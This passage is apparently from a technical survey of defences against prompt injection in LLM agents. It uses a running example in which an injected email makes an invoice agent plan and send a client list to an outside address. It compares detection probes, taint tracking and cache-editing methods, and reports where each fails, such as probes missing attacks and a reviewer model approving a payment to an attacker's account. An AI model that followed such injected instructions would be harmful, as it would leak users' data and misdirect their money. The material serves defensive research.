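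To separate the injection from its surroundings, the researchers compared each attack with four other versions of the same point in the task. A "clean twin" has no injection. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice, such as a meeting moving to Friday. A third version contains an instruction for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The fourth, a plain-text attack, keeps the attacker's request but drops the formatting. The researchers then trained new probes with clean runs and look-alikes among the negative examples and plain-text attacks among the positive ones.

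| What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instruction for a human | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

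The percentages are medians over the six models at the default threshold. The standard probes partly detected the injection itself, since they ranked attacks above clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. But they also flagged most clean twins. Part of the improvement came from a better classifier. When trained on the standard data, it flagged 59% of clean twins, and the new examples reduced that to 17%.

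The new probes also have weaknesses. In applications not included in their training, they missed 42% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the new probes still flagged 49% of the notices in applications included in their training. All the results come from one benchmark, and the probes learned to detect whether the agent had read an injection, not whether it would obey. The study did not test AEGIS or Anthropic's probes, so it doesn't show whether they have the same fault.

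A plain text classifier, which doesn't use hidden states, had the same fault. When trained on the standard data, it flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications. Training with matched examples reduced this to 4%. The other trained detectors could have learned similar shortcuts if their clean and injected examples differed in some incidental way.

False alarms matter much more if an alarm leads straight to deletion. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the workload for traffic in which 1% of tool results carry an attack. At the default threshold, the standard probe flagged 315,000 of every million results in familiar applications and the new one flagged 74,000, although only 10,000 contained attacks. If the probe is only a first filter, each alarm leads to an extra check of perhaps a second. If the system deleted every flagged result, the agent would lose about 30% of its legitimate data with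 the standard probe. A stricter threshold reduced the alarms to about 20,000 for both probes. The new probe then caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard one caught 79%. In new applications they caught almost the same share, 82% and 80%.

### Searching after the agent has read the text

Most of these methods clean a tool result before the agent reads it. At that stage there is no suffix to repair, and a mistake only leaves some text missing. The same methods can still search the third email at step five, because the runtime keeps the text. To edit the cache, the operator must also convert the marked words into exact token positions.

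But by then the agent has written text of its own. Its plan to "send the client list" reads like its plan to pay the invoice, so a program that looks for a stranger's commands in tool results has no obvious way to tell the two plans apart. Wrongly deleting legitimate text also does more harm at this stage. If the program removes the caterer's account number after the agent has planned the payment, the plan refers to a number that is no longer in the context. The agent might make one up, or reopen the emails and read the attacker's line again.

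A later search has more evidence. Rennervate, for example, can measure attention from the response only after the model starts writing it. A defender can also test a suspected span by rerunning the agent without it. Some defences avoid the search by applying the same edit to everything that tools return.

A probe of the kind Kale and Vishwanath tested checks for an injection after the agent has read a tool result but before it replies. In the invoice episode, an alarm at that point would come before the agent had written the plan, the note or the message, so the operator would only need to close the cached-state route. However, the probe doesn't identify the injected text. The mail tool returned all three emails together, so the operator would still need another method to find the injected line without losing the invoice.

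### When there is no instruction to find

Suppose the attacker sends a different third email, which appears to come from the caterer and says that the caterer's bank account has changed. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks the agent for something other than what the user requested. This email doesn't meet that definition, because it contains no command and the user did ask the agent to pay the caterer.

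Geng and colleagues acknowledge that PISanitizer cannot handle such cases. Their example is a planted sentence that recommends a malicious software package. A model may repeat the recommendation when someone asks which package to use. They also tested attacks that combined an instruction with false data. PISanitizer removed the instructions and cut attack success from 75% to zero, but the model's score on the user's task recovered only to 0.67, compared with 0.76 without an attack, because some of the attacker's data remained. Comparing sentences with the request would not help with the false account number either, because a sentence that says where to send the money closely matches the request to "pay the caterer".

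*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a program that checks where a payment is going before it is sent. The program looks for the account number in the user's request or in a tool field reserved for identities, such as the recipient of an earlier transaction. A number found only in the body of an email fails the check. This blocks the false account without anyone having to find the false sentence, but it also blocks the real account if the caterer's invoice gives the number in the body of an email.

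SPILLWAY therefore lets a language model review some of the refused payments. In one test, this model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. To prevent this, Lim and colleagues added a fixed rule that deletes any claim that a payee's account has changed, and the reviewer may not approve a payment to an account in the deleted text. For these payments, the defence again depends on finding the right words to delete. On two sets of 144 banking attacks that they had not used to write the rules, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded in one set and none in the other. The rule would presumably also delete a true notice from a caterer who had changed banks.

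Geng and colleagues suggest that a person confirm sensitive actions such as payments. That person would have to compare the false account with something other than the email, such as last month's invoice, to catch it.

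## How can the spread of injected content be traced?

Suppose the operator of the invoice agent has found the line about the client list. The agent's plan contains one step that came from that line and two that the user asked for. To repair the episode without discarding all of it, the operator needs to know which later items depend on the attacker's text. In taint tracking, the runtime records this by labeling untrusted data when it arrives and passing the label on to whatever the agent computes from it.

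### Labels and the rules for passing them on

The theory goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. In a lattice of labels, some labels are stricter than others, and any two have a join, written ⊔, the least strict label at least as strict as both. With two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), T ⊔ T = T and every other combination gives U. If a program adds an untrusted number to a trusted one, the sum is untrusted.

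*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes more detailed labels that list everyone who could have written the data. The join of two labels is the union of their lists, so text that combines an email from Alice with one from Bob has the label {Alice, Bob}. For secrets, the label lists the permitted readers and the join is the intersection, since only someone allowed to read both documents may read the combination.

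Whoever sets up a tracker chooses the sources, where untrusted or secret data enters, and the sinks, where the tracker checks labels before the program acts. For the invoice agent, the inbox would be a source, and sending email and paying money would be sinks. TaintDroid, which Enck and colleagues introduced in 2010, tracked private data on smartphones this way while apps ran. If an app copied a phone number into an outgoing message, the message got the number's label too.

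Copying data is an explicit flow, and using it to make a decision is an implicit flow. For example, if a program sends "yes" when a secret number is above 100 and "no" otherwise, the recipient learns whether the number is above 100, even though the program never copies it into the message. Costa and colleagues count TaintDroid among the systems that stop only explicit flows. *SPA* (2026), a defence for agents that work across several requests, also covers implicit flows. It gives the current branch of the agent's plan a "program-counter label" based on the data that the branch depends on, and every step in the branch inherits that label. If the agent sends an email because a web page contains the word "urgent", the email therefore counts as untrusted, even if the user wrote all of it.

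A tracker that ignores implicit flows misses attacks, but one that follows all of them can label most of what the program does. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent conversations, a guarantee that leaves out control flow is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. Language models are a clear example because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text.

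### The invoice episode with labels

A tracker can follow each value through an ordinary program, but in a language model any input token may influence any output token. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats label propagation through these models as an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that the output has the combined labels of all the inputs.

The table applies this rule to the invoice episode. The last column gives the true answer, which the tracker doesn't know.

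| Item | Label | Possible writers | Depends on the attacker's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | T | Operator | No |
| User's request | T | User | No |
| Call to the mail tool | T | Operator, user | No |
| Email about the meeting | U | Colleague | No |
| Caterer's invoice | U | Caterer | No |
| Third email | U | Stranger | Contains it |
| Plan to summarise the emails and pay the invoice | U | All five | No |
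| Plan to send the client list | U | All five | Yes |
| Note in the memory file | U | All five | Yes |
| Message to the outside address, and its confirmation | U | All five | Yes |
| Call to send the client list | U | All five | Yes |
| Call to pay the invoice, not yet made | U | All five | No |

Everything from the plan onwards has the same label, so the labels can't separate the attacker's work from the user's. Security researchers call this label creep, over-tainting or taint explosion.

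The labels are still good at blocking attacks. A runtime that allowed actions with outside consequences only when the call was trusted would have stopped the message at step four, but it would also refuse to pay the caterer. Costa and colleagues tested such a policy on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a basic agent. After they set aside misjudged cases, no attacks succeeded. Benign utility fell from 75% to 37% on office tasks, from 99% to 38% on banking and from 93% to 20% on Slack. It held up only on travel bookings, where the policy let many tools run on untrusted data as long as no secrets leaked.

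The note needs a label that outlasts the session. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for agents, stores labels with files, so a later command that reads the note inherits its label. But one label covers the whole file, so if the invoice agent appended its note to a file of fifty harmless ones, all of them would be marked untrusted.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that tries to keep the agent's context trusted. Its planner, the program that decides when to query the model and when to call a tool, labels every message, tool argument and tool result. When a result has a stricter label than the context, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as #read_emails_0. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents.

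To summarise the emails, the agent passes the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The summary is stored in another variable. The attacker's line could still make the isolated model write a false or empty summary, but the line never enters the context in which the main model chooses its next tool call.

When a task requires the main model to use information from the data, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. If the user says "create a calendar event if someone asks for a meeting", the isolated model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the main model receives only that answer. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a single bit, and a policy may treat one bit as too little to hijack an agent.

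The caterer's invoice is harder to handle safely. The isolated model can extract the amount and the account number, and the main model can pass both to the payment tool without seeing them. A policy that requires trusted arguments would block the payment, because both values came from the invoice. A policy that only requires a trusted decision to pay would allow it, because the user made that decision, but it would also allow a payment to a thief whose email gave a false account number.

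With its policies switched on, FIDES also let no attack through in the AgentDojo test. With FIDES, GPT-4o completed about 50% of the unattacked tasks on average across the four applications, compared with 42% for the basic agent under the same policies and 84% for the basic agent without them. FIDES's lead over the basic agent under policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which handled the variables better. Hiding data was not enough without the policies, because GPT-4o could open an untrusted variable and continue working. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the basic agent. The labels in this test were also unusually good, since the researchers marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses.

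The formal guarantee is narrower than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take one fixed sequence of steps and let g be its combined effect on stored data. If two starting states d₁ and d₂ look the same to an outsider, they must still look the same afterwards:

d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Here =_L means the two states agree on all public data. Because the sequence is fixed, the property doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If the agent emails the caterer only when a certain name is on the client list, the email reveals that the name is there. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because full noninterference would in effect bar an agent from writing anything public once it had read anything secret.

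### Keeping only the labels that mattered

A less strict rule would drop the labels of inputs that made no difference. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test this by removing the more strictly labelled documents from the context and checking how likely the model still finds its original answer. They measure this by perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

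(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Lower perplexity means a more likely answer. If it rises by no more than a set tolerance, the removed documents count as unnecessary.

Suppose the model gave each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. Without the third email, the second token's probability drops to 0.02 and the perplexity rises to 10. The increase of 8 is far above the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents, so the answer keeps the third email's label.

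When documents pass the perplexity test as unnecessary, the system discards the original answer instead of relabeling it, and generates a new one from the remaining documents. The new answer can't depend on text the model never received, so its label is safe even if an attacker fooled the test. This requires extra model calls. With only two labels, the search needs one comparison, but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents.

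Siddiqui and colleagues tried this on 40 short agent conversations, 20 of which didn't need the untrusted document. The method found 17 of those 20 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 19 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Asking the models directly which documents had influenced them found 9 and 16, respectively. On questions about news articles, the smaller model improved the label in only 57% of the cases where this was possible. An attacker can also lower these numbers by adding distracting text that makes the untrusted document seem necessary.

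The perplexity test would leave the label on the invoice agent's plan, because the attacker's line did change the plan. A policy could then block the plan, but regenerating it would be more useful. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the system can skip the search if it knows in advance which label the output must have. The operator could therefore ask for a new plan based on everything except the stranger's email. This plan would have new words as well as new cached states, whereas exact removal keeps the old words. However, the method also treats the model's own earlier outputs as documents, so the operator would have to exclude the old plan and the note too.

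Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure how much influence a span has instead of deciding whether it has any. They consider tiny changes to the vectors that represent the span's tokens and calculate how far these would shift the model's next-token probabilities. The flow from the span is

½ Σ log(1 + τ sᵢ),

where τ sets the size of the changes and sᵢ is the output's sensitivity to changes in direction i. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The flow into the agent's recommendation was 82 bits from the injected text, 27 from the system prompt and 16 from the remaining context.

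Štorek and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very small changes, this measure does not underestimate the true flow. But deleting an email is a large change, so the proof doesn't show what the agent would have done without the email. In most of their tests, the measure separated successful attacks from other runs better than RTBAS, an earlier tracker that follows attention. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could also stand in for one 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy, so a customer of a closed model might be able to use the method. A large flow isn't proof of an attack, because the caterer's account number should have a large influence on the payment.

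### Following paraphrases, decisions and stored notes

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces influence from the log of a finished run. Its system, NeuroTaint, builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and labels each call with the sources that could have reached it. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and restores them when the agent reads it back. If the invoice agent opened its note next week, the graph would still connect the note to the third email.

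At each sink, NeuroTaint checks the action for traces of the source. It first looks for a unique marker it had added to the tool result, then for overlapping text, and then for similar meaning, comparing both the whole document and short sections of it. In the invoice episode, the overlapping text might be the outside address, which appears in both the third email and the message. If nothing matches, NeuroTaint replaces the source with something neutral in a copy of the history and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call.

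This last step can catch an instruction that changes which tool the agent uses without any of its words appearing in the call. But the language model only predicts what the agent would have done, and the standard in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* requires running the agent again from the changed history.

Cai and colleagues also created TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from the source is meant to influence the sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 flows and raised false alarms in 16 of the other 200 scenarios. A version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

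| How the content reaches the action | Scenarios | NeuroTaint found | FIDES found |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact marker survives | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| The agent copies part of the text | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| The agent uses a short passage from a long document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| The agent rewords the text, sometimes across sessions | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| The text affects only the decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |

Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved repeated rewording or delayed reuse. Its false alarms were mostly outputs that happened to share a topic with the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

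The gap between the two systems probably exaggerates NeuroTaint's advantage. The FIDES version raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. Cai and colleagues also say FIDES can't detect a case in which a poisoned search result redirects an agent to a different tool. But under Costa and colleagues' own rule, the call to that tool would be untrusted because the model had already read the search result. On two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of flows, the two systems performed almost identically. TaintBench's labels come from the design of each scenario, so they don't show that the text influenced the agent in a particular run.

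NeuroTaint audits a run afterwards, so it could not have stopped the message at step four. This limitation matters less for repair, because the log up to step five already exists when the monitor raises its alarm.

### Carrying on after a block

Under the conservative rule, labels only get stricter, so once the invoice agent has read the emails, its context stays untrusted for the rest of the episode. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that, in their own system, reading more cannot unblock a call that failed because the context was not trusted enough.

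APPA therefore gives a blocked agent a fixed set of ways to continue. The agent can complete a required earlier step, or pass the data through an approved program that cleans it or establishes its label. It can ask an authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, to approve one exact call. The approval doesn't change the context's label or carry over to later calls. The agent can also read risky data in a disposable branch, which starts with a copy of the main agent's context and label.

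Before the branch opens the emails, the main agent sets the format of the answer, such as yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a list, but never free text. The runtime checks the format and discards the branch's transcript. If a branch had read the emails and returned only the amount due, the attacker's line would never have entered the main agent's context, and nobody would need to remove it. A hijacked branch could still return a wrong amount, so the company has to decide whether to trust the number. Discarding the transcript also would not undo any message the branch had sent.

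Opening a branch at step five is too late, because the branch would inherit the injected line, the plan and the untrusted label. A person could still approve the caterer's payment as a single call, but the agent would then finish that part of its task with the attacker's instruction still in its context.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate workflows built to test recovery. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks on the first benchmark and 87% to 91% on the second. Giving agents ways to continue greatly increased task completion. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without suggested remedies, though no attacks succeeded in either case.

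Two configurations of FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, completing 36% to 46% of tasks and letting 26% to 35% of attacks through. But the policies the researchers gave FIDES left out several rules tested by the benchmark, such as who may receive a document. On AgentThreatBench with DeepSeek V4 Flash, both FIDES configurations completed more tasks than APPA, but they also let some attacks through.

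### Using the record for removal

A taint record lets the operator sort the invoice agent's context at step five, much as administrators use dependency graphs to repair a computer after an intrusion. The operator can keep everything before the attacker's line, along with its cached states. The operator can also keep the text of the tool confirmations but has to recompute their cached states. The plan and the note contain the attacker's demand, so the operator should discard them and have the agent plan again. The record also lists the message at step four, which someone has to handle outside the model.

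How much the operator can keep depends on the tracker. The conservative labels mark everything the agent wrote after reading the emails, so an operator who follows them has to start again from the mail tool's reply. A finer tracker such as NeuroTaint would let the operator keep more, but any flow it missed could leave part of the attack in place. On TaintBench, NeuroTaint sometimes missed items like a reworded note.

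The labels also depend on someone marking the sources correctly. If the attacker's line had arrived in a file that the company treats as trusted, the plan, the note and the message would all have been labeled trusted.

Even a perfect record doesn't change the model's internal states, because the runtime stores labels separately from the keys and values in the cache. If the operator deleted the attacker's line and marked the context as trusted again, the policy would allow the agent to send email even though the line still influenced the cached states of the later text. Siddiqui and colleagues' method produces an answer free of the excluded text, but only by running the model again without it.

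## Can the model's cache be edited to erase an instruction?

Once the operator of the invoice agent knows which line is the attacker's, they can remove it exactly, but most of the computation goes into reprocessing later text whose words haven't changed. Editing the cache directly might avoid this recomputation. With KVEraser, Li and colleagues overwrite the cache entries for the injected span and leave the rest alone. *CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) switches off a small part of the cache for all outside text, without locating the span, so that the model treats the text as data rather than as instructions.

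### Writing new entries for the injected span

KVEraser replaces the cached key and value of every token in the erased span, at every layer, and leaves the cached states before and after the span unchanged. The new block is as long as the old one, so later tokens keep their positions and their keys don't need to be rotated.

The suffix states still hold traces of e, and the new block has to offset them. Li and colleagues describe the aim for a single attention layer. Suppose a later token attends to position j with weight w_j and reads the value v_j from the original cache. After exact removal, the weight and value would be w̃_j and ṽ_j. With the edited cache, they are ŵ_j and v̂_j. Ideally,

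Σ_{j in e} ŵ_j v̂_j ≈ Σ_{j in s} (w̃_j ṽ_j − w_j v_j).

The equation sets the new block's contribution equal to the gap between what the suffix should contribute and what it does contribute. In the toy calculation with two-number vectors, the replacement value (1.6, −0.6) closed this gap for one query. Attention weights add up to one across the whole cache, so changing one block shifts all the others. Li and colleagues therefore use the equation only as a guide and train for the right behaviour instead.

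The eraser that writes the block is the model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights with about 0.6% as many parameters as the model. The server switches the adapter on to write the block and off for everything else. The eraser reads e with the cached states of p available, but it reads neither the suffix nor the user's next request. One edit can therefore serve any number of later requests, and a long suffix adds no computation to writing the block. But the eraser has to cancel the effect of e on text it never reads. Giving it more to read did not help. On three sets of questions, a full-size version of the eraser averaged 87.9% correct answers with the standard inputs, 87.1% with the request added and 84.4% with part of the suffix added.

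### Training the eraser

Each training example needs a record of what the model would have done without e. Li and colleagues delete e from the text, let the unmodified model answer a request u, and save the answer a₁ … a_N. They then adjust the adapter so that the model gives the same answer from the edited cache, by minimising

L = −Σ_{t=1}^{N} log P(a_t | edited cache, u, a₁ … a_{t−1}).

The loss is low when the model, working from the edited cache, assigns a high probability to each token of the clean answer. The training target is therefore the condition for functional removal, except that it uses one saved answer per example instead of all the likely ones.

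The first of two training stages teaches the eraser to remove text in general, using 80,000 examples made from Wikipedia. A program inserts a related 100-token passage into a long article, and the model has to find the text just before or after a given phrase. If the phrase borders the inserted passage, the correct answer is the article text on the other side of the passage, so the eraser has to make the passage disappear. If the phrase is elsewhere, the eraser has to leave the rest of the article readable. Without examples of the second kind, the eraser could learn to damage the cache around the edit.

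The second stage uses about 11,500 examples from three tasks. In one, the model looks up numbers planted in a long text. In another, it answers questions about documents that contain a misleading passage. In the third, it picks the next tool after reading a malicious skill file, a document meant to teach an agent how to do a job. The researchers kept only passages that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and skill files that had made the model switch to the attacker's tool. Both stages together took less than a day and a half on two graphics processors.

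### How well it erases

Li and colleagues compared KVEraser with full recomputation, which removes e exactly, and with three methods that need less computation than full recomputation. Delete-and-shift drops the entries of e and rotates the later keys to their new positions. Instruction-only forgetting leaves the cache unchanged and tells the model to ignore the passage. Partial repair recomputes 15% of the suffix, either just after e or at the end, next to the user's request.

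The planted-number test puts two sentences into a long text, each giving a different number for the same key. The edit should erase the earlier sentence, so the model should answer with only the later number. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B in this test, at lengths from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and for Qwen3-8B in the other two tests.

| Method | Planted numbers (Llama) | 822 questions (Qwen) | 100 tool choices (Qwen) | Attacker's tool chosen |
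|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-shift | 0–3% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| Instruction-only forgetting | 5–51% | 24% | 62% | 38% |
| Partial repair after e | 22–31% | 80% | 42% | 44% |
| Partial repair near the request | 21–34% | 60% | 55% | 36% |
| KVEraser | 100% | 89% | 86% | 14% |

KVEraser matched full recomputation on planted numbers with Llama and nearly matched it with Qwen. One of KVEraser's errors with Qwen at 32,000 tokens was giving the right number twice. Full recomputation did better than KVEraser on the questions and the tool choices. The gap is clearest for Llama, which the researchers tested only on questions it could answer from the clean text. Full recomputation therefore scored 100% on all three question sets, while KVEraser scored 94%, 90% and 94%.

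In the planted-number test, the type of wrong answer depended on the method. A model told to ignore the first sentence often gave both numbers, so the number it was supposed to ignore was still available to it. After delete-and-shift or partial repair, the model often gave the right number along with others that appeared in neither sentence. Those failures look like damage from a mismatched cache, so the scores near zero don't mean that the erased number survived.

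In the tool test, the skill file came before the tool documentation and the conversation, so both were in the suffix. Some files contained an instruction to name a particular tool, and others contained a false notice that a tool had moved. Delete-and-shift removed all of the file's entries from the cache, but the model still chose the attacker's tool in 53 of 100 cases. This is good evidence that an instruction can act through the cached-state route alone.

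KVEraser blocked much of that route, but in all 14 of its failures the agent chose the attacker's tool. An agent chooses tools many times, and if each of five later choices carried an independent 14% risk, the chance of it choosing the attacker's tool at least once would be 53%. In practice, the failures would probably cluster in certain episodes, which would lower that figure. On the questions, about half of KVEraser's 94 errors repeated the misleading passage.

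Longer spans were somewhat harder to erase. With an eraser trained on spans of up to 100 tokens, without the tool examples, the model answered 85% of questions correctly after 20 tokens were erased, 80% after 100 and 78% after 1,000. An operator who was unsure which line of an email was the attack could therefore try to erase the whole email, but the model would also lose the rest of its contents.

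### Telling the model to forget

Instruction-only forgetting is the only low-compute method in the table that a customer of a closed model could use, because it needs no access to the cache. It failed on three-quarters of the questions. The passage and all the states it influenced remain in the cache, and the new instruction can only counteract their effect.

A larger study also found that models don't reliably forget on request. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, built a benchmark of 2,000 multi-turn dialogues to test whether models can disregard some information and keep the rest. Models did well when there was nothing to forget but struggled when they had to disregard something.

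Training can make a model act as if it has forgotten something without removing the information. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) fine-tuned models to reply that they had forgotten a topic when asked to, which prompts alone had not achieved. The layers before the last one still pointed to the real answer, and only the final layer switched to the reply "forgot". The paper describes this as pretending to forget. An injected instruction handled this way would be suppressed but would remain available to later steps.

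The same problem affects saved notes. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems for agents on 50 long dialogues with 135 requests to forget something. To pass, a system had to store the fact, remove it when asked, keep unrelated memories, still be able to learn a similar fact later and resist attempts to extract the old one. No system did all of this for more than 1.5% of the requests. Some left the fact easy to extract, and others deleted far more than the user had asked.

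One cause is duplication. A memory system may store the same information as a raw conversation turn, an extracted fact and a compressed note. If the invoice agent's memory worked this way, deleting the note about payments could leave two copies of the attacker's rule. This benchmark tested personal details that users had disclosed, and an injected rule that an agent acts on might be easier or harder to remove.

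### Recomputing only part of the suffix

Of the alternatives that need little compute, partial repair just after e did best on questions but did poorly on tool choices. Recomputing a single stretch of text may miss the states that matter. Yang and colleagues found that some influential states lie deep in the suffix, and designed PatchKV to choose the states more carefully.

Before deployment, PatchKV runs many pairs of original and edited contexts to measure how far past an edit the old values tend to be wrong. A small statistical model then predicts this distance from the lengths of the text before, inside and after the edit. The prediction is deliberately high, because recomputing too much only takes extra time. PatchKV selects the tokens within that distance, plus the 1.5% of tokens outside it that received the most attention in the original context. It rounds the selection up to blocks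 of 32 tokens and recomputes them, which was about 9% of the text after the edit in one set of tests. Everything else comes from the saved cache, with the keys rotated to their new positions and some entries stored at lower precision.

Across three models and three sets of questions, the first token of the answer arrived 2.5 to 3.9 times sooner than with full recomputation. F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale to 100, were 7 to 89 points higher than when the server reused the old suffix without repair.

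In several tests PatchKV even outscored full recomputation, once by 9 points. The edits had replaced part of the context with a summary. Yang and colleagues explain that PatchKV kept states the model had computed from the full text, and that these could preserve evidence the summary left out. That helps with question answering, but after an attack the same states could preserve the instruction that the operator had just deleted. Yang and colleagues built the system for speed and did not test it on injections.

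### The cost of an edit

Suppose the prefix has 4,000 tokens, the injected span 100 and the suffix 20,000. Since each token attends to itself and all earlier ones, processing L tokens after a cached prefix of length p takes

L × p + L(L + 1)/2

comparisons between a query and a key, in every layer and attention head.

- Full recomputation processes the suffix: 20,000 × 4,000 + 20,000 × 20,001/2 = 280,010,000 comparisons.
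- KVEraser processes the injected span: 100 × 4,000 + 100 × 101/2 = 405,050 comparisons.

The edit needs about 690 times fewer, but in the tests with Qwen, KVEraser was only 2.9 to 4.4 times faster on questions and 10.7 times faster on tool choices.

Part of the difference comes from length. The median context was about 5,000 to 6,700 tokens for questions, depending on the dataset, and about 10,900 for tool choices. Besides computing attention, the model also multiplies every token's vector by large weight matrices. That work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so it differs by a factor of 200 in the example. Because a graphics processor handles many tokens in parallel, 100 tokens take much more than a 200th of the time for 20,000.

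The measured times also include reading the request and writing the answer, which every method must do. If recomputation took 1 second, the edit 0.02 seconds and the answer 0.1 seconds, the edit would be fifty times faster than recomputation, but the whole process would be only about nine times faster. Answer length distorts the comparison further. With Llama at 1,000 tokens, delete-and-shift took longer than full recomputation, and Li and colleagues note that failed edits often lead to longer, wrong answers.

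KVEraser's speed advantage grows with context length. On 100 planted-number examples of 32,000 tokens, Llama took 664 seconds with full recomputation and 32 seconds with KVEraser. But full recomputation, which is exact, still took only 6.6 seconds per example on one graphics processor. An operator who has just learned that the agent is about to send the client list outside the company can probably wait that long, especially since KVEraser sometimes leaves the attack working. Editing makes more sense with much longer contexts or larger models, or if a system has to remove something every few steps.

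### When the agent wrote part of the suffix

Li and colleagues assume that someone has already found the injected span. They erased one continuous span per context and left repeated edits to future work, so they did not test an instruction split between two emails. None of their contexts exceeded 32,000 tokens. After each edit, the model only had to produce a number, a brief answer or the name of a tool. An agent may go on to write thousands of tokens, each attending to the unrepaired suffix with different weights, and the new block would have to offset the instruction's traces in that suffix for every token.

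A more basic limit is that nobody had acted on e before the edit, whereas the invoice agent's suffix includes a plan to send the client list. KVEraser is trained to reproduce the answer the model gives after reading p and then s. If s contains that plan, that answer may be to send the list, so even with a perfect eraser, the injected instruction could still influence the agent through the written plan.

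The operator could also discard the agent's plan and let it plan again. The agent began writing right after the third email, so only the last few sentences of that email and any tool confirmations worth keeping would remain between the injected line and the new plan. Recomputing that text would take little compute, so an approximate edit would save almost nothing. KVEraser is most useful when the injection is followed by a long stretch of text that the agent didn't write, such as tool documentation after a malicious skill file.

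### Masking part of the cache

CachePrune requires only that the part of the prompt that came from outside be identified. It leaves the injected text in the cache, where the model can still read it, and is designed to remove whatever makes the model treat that text as an instruction.

Wang and colleagues look for positions in the key and value vectors that promote obedience to injected text. Let h_t^i be the number in position i for token t. They take prompts that contain an injected instruction and compare two responses: a poisoned one, which follows the injection, and a clean one, which answers the user. The attribution loss is

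L = P(first token of the poisoned response) − P(first token of the clean response),

averaged over the prompts, and the score of each cached number is

a_t^i = h_t^i × ∂L/∂h_t^i.

The score estimates how much L would fall if that number became zero. For example, if the number is 2 and L rises by 0.03 per unit, the score is 0.06. Each position's overall score is its highest score on any token of the outside text.

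The mask can be based on the response's first token alone because that token often determines which instruction the model will follow. With Llama 3 8B on the SQuAD question set, a first-token mask cut attack success to 7.4%, compared with 14.8% for a mask based on the whole response.

Some positions that promote obedience also help the model use the text to answer the user, so Wang and colleagues calculate each position's share of the total score for poisoned responses and its share for clean ones. Where both shares are positive, a position qualifies for the mask only if its poisoned share is more than three times its clean share. They select up to 0.5% of all positions from those that qualify and set them to zero for every token of outside text. The selection rule matters more with a larger mask. When the mask covered 5% of positions, the F1 score on unattacked questions was 27.5 with the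 rule and 6.5 without it.

Eight example prompts are enough to choose the mask, and masking adds no time when the model writes its response. The table shows attack success before and after masking.

| Model | SQuAD questions | HotpotQA questions | WildChat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.9% → 7.4% | 69.0% → 15.2% | 14.5% → 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.0% → 0.7% | 25.6% → 5.5% | 2.0% → 0.3% |
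| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.2% → 0.7% | 21.7% → 1.8% | 3.3% → 1.9% |

F1 scores on unattacked questions stayed about the same or rose slightly. Most of the masked positions were in keys rather than values, and in the middle layers, so the mask seems to change how the model attends to outside text more than what it learns from that text. The mask also worked on attacks unlike the ones used to choose it, though less well. For injected requests written in ordinary language, a mask chosen using coding requests reduced the attack success rate from 45.2% to 16.9%, while a mask chosen using the same kind of attack reduced it to 9.2%.

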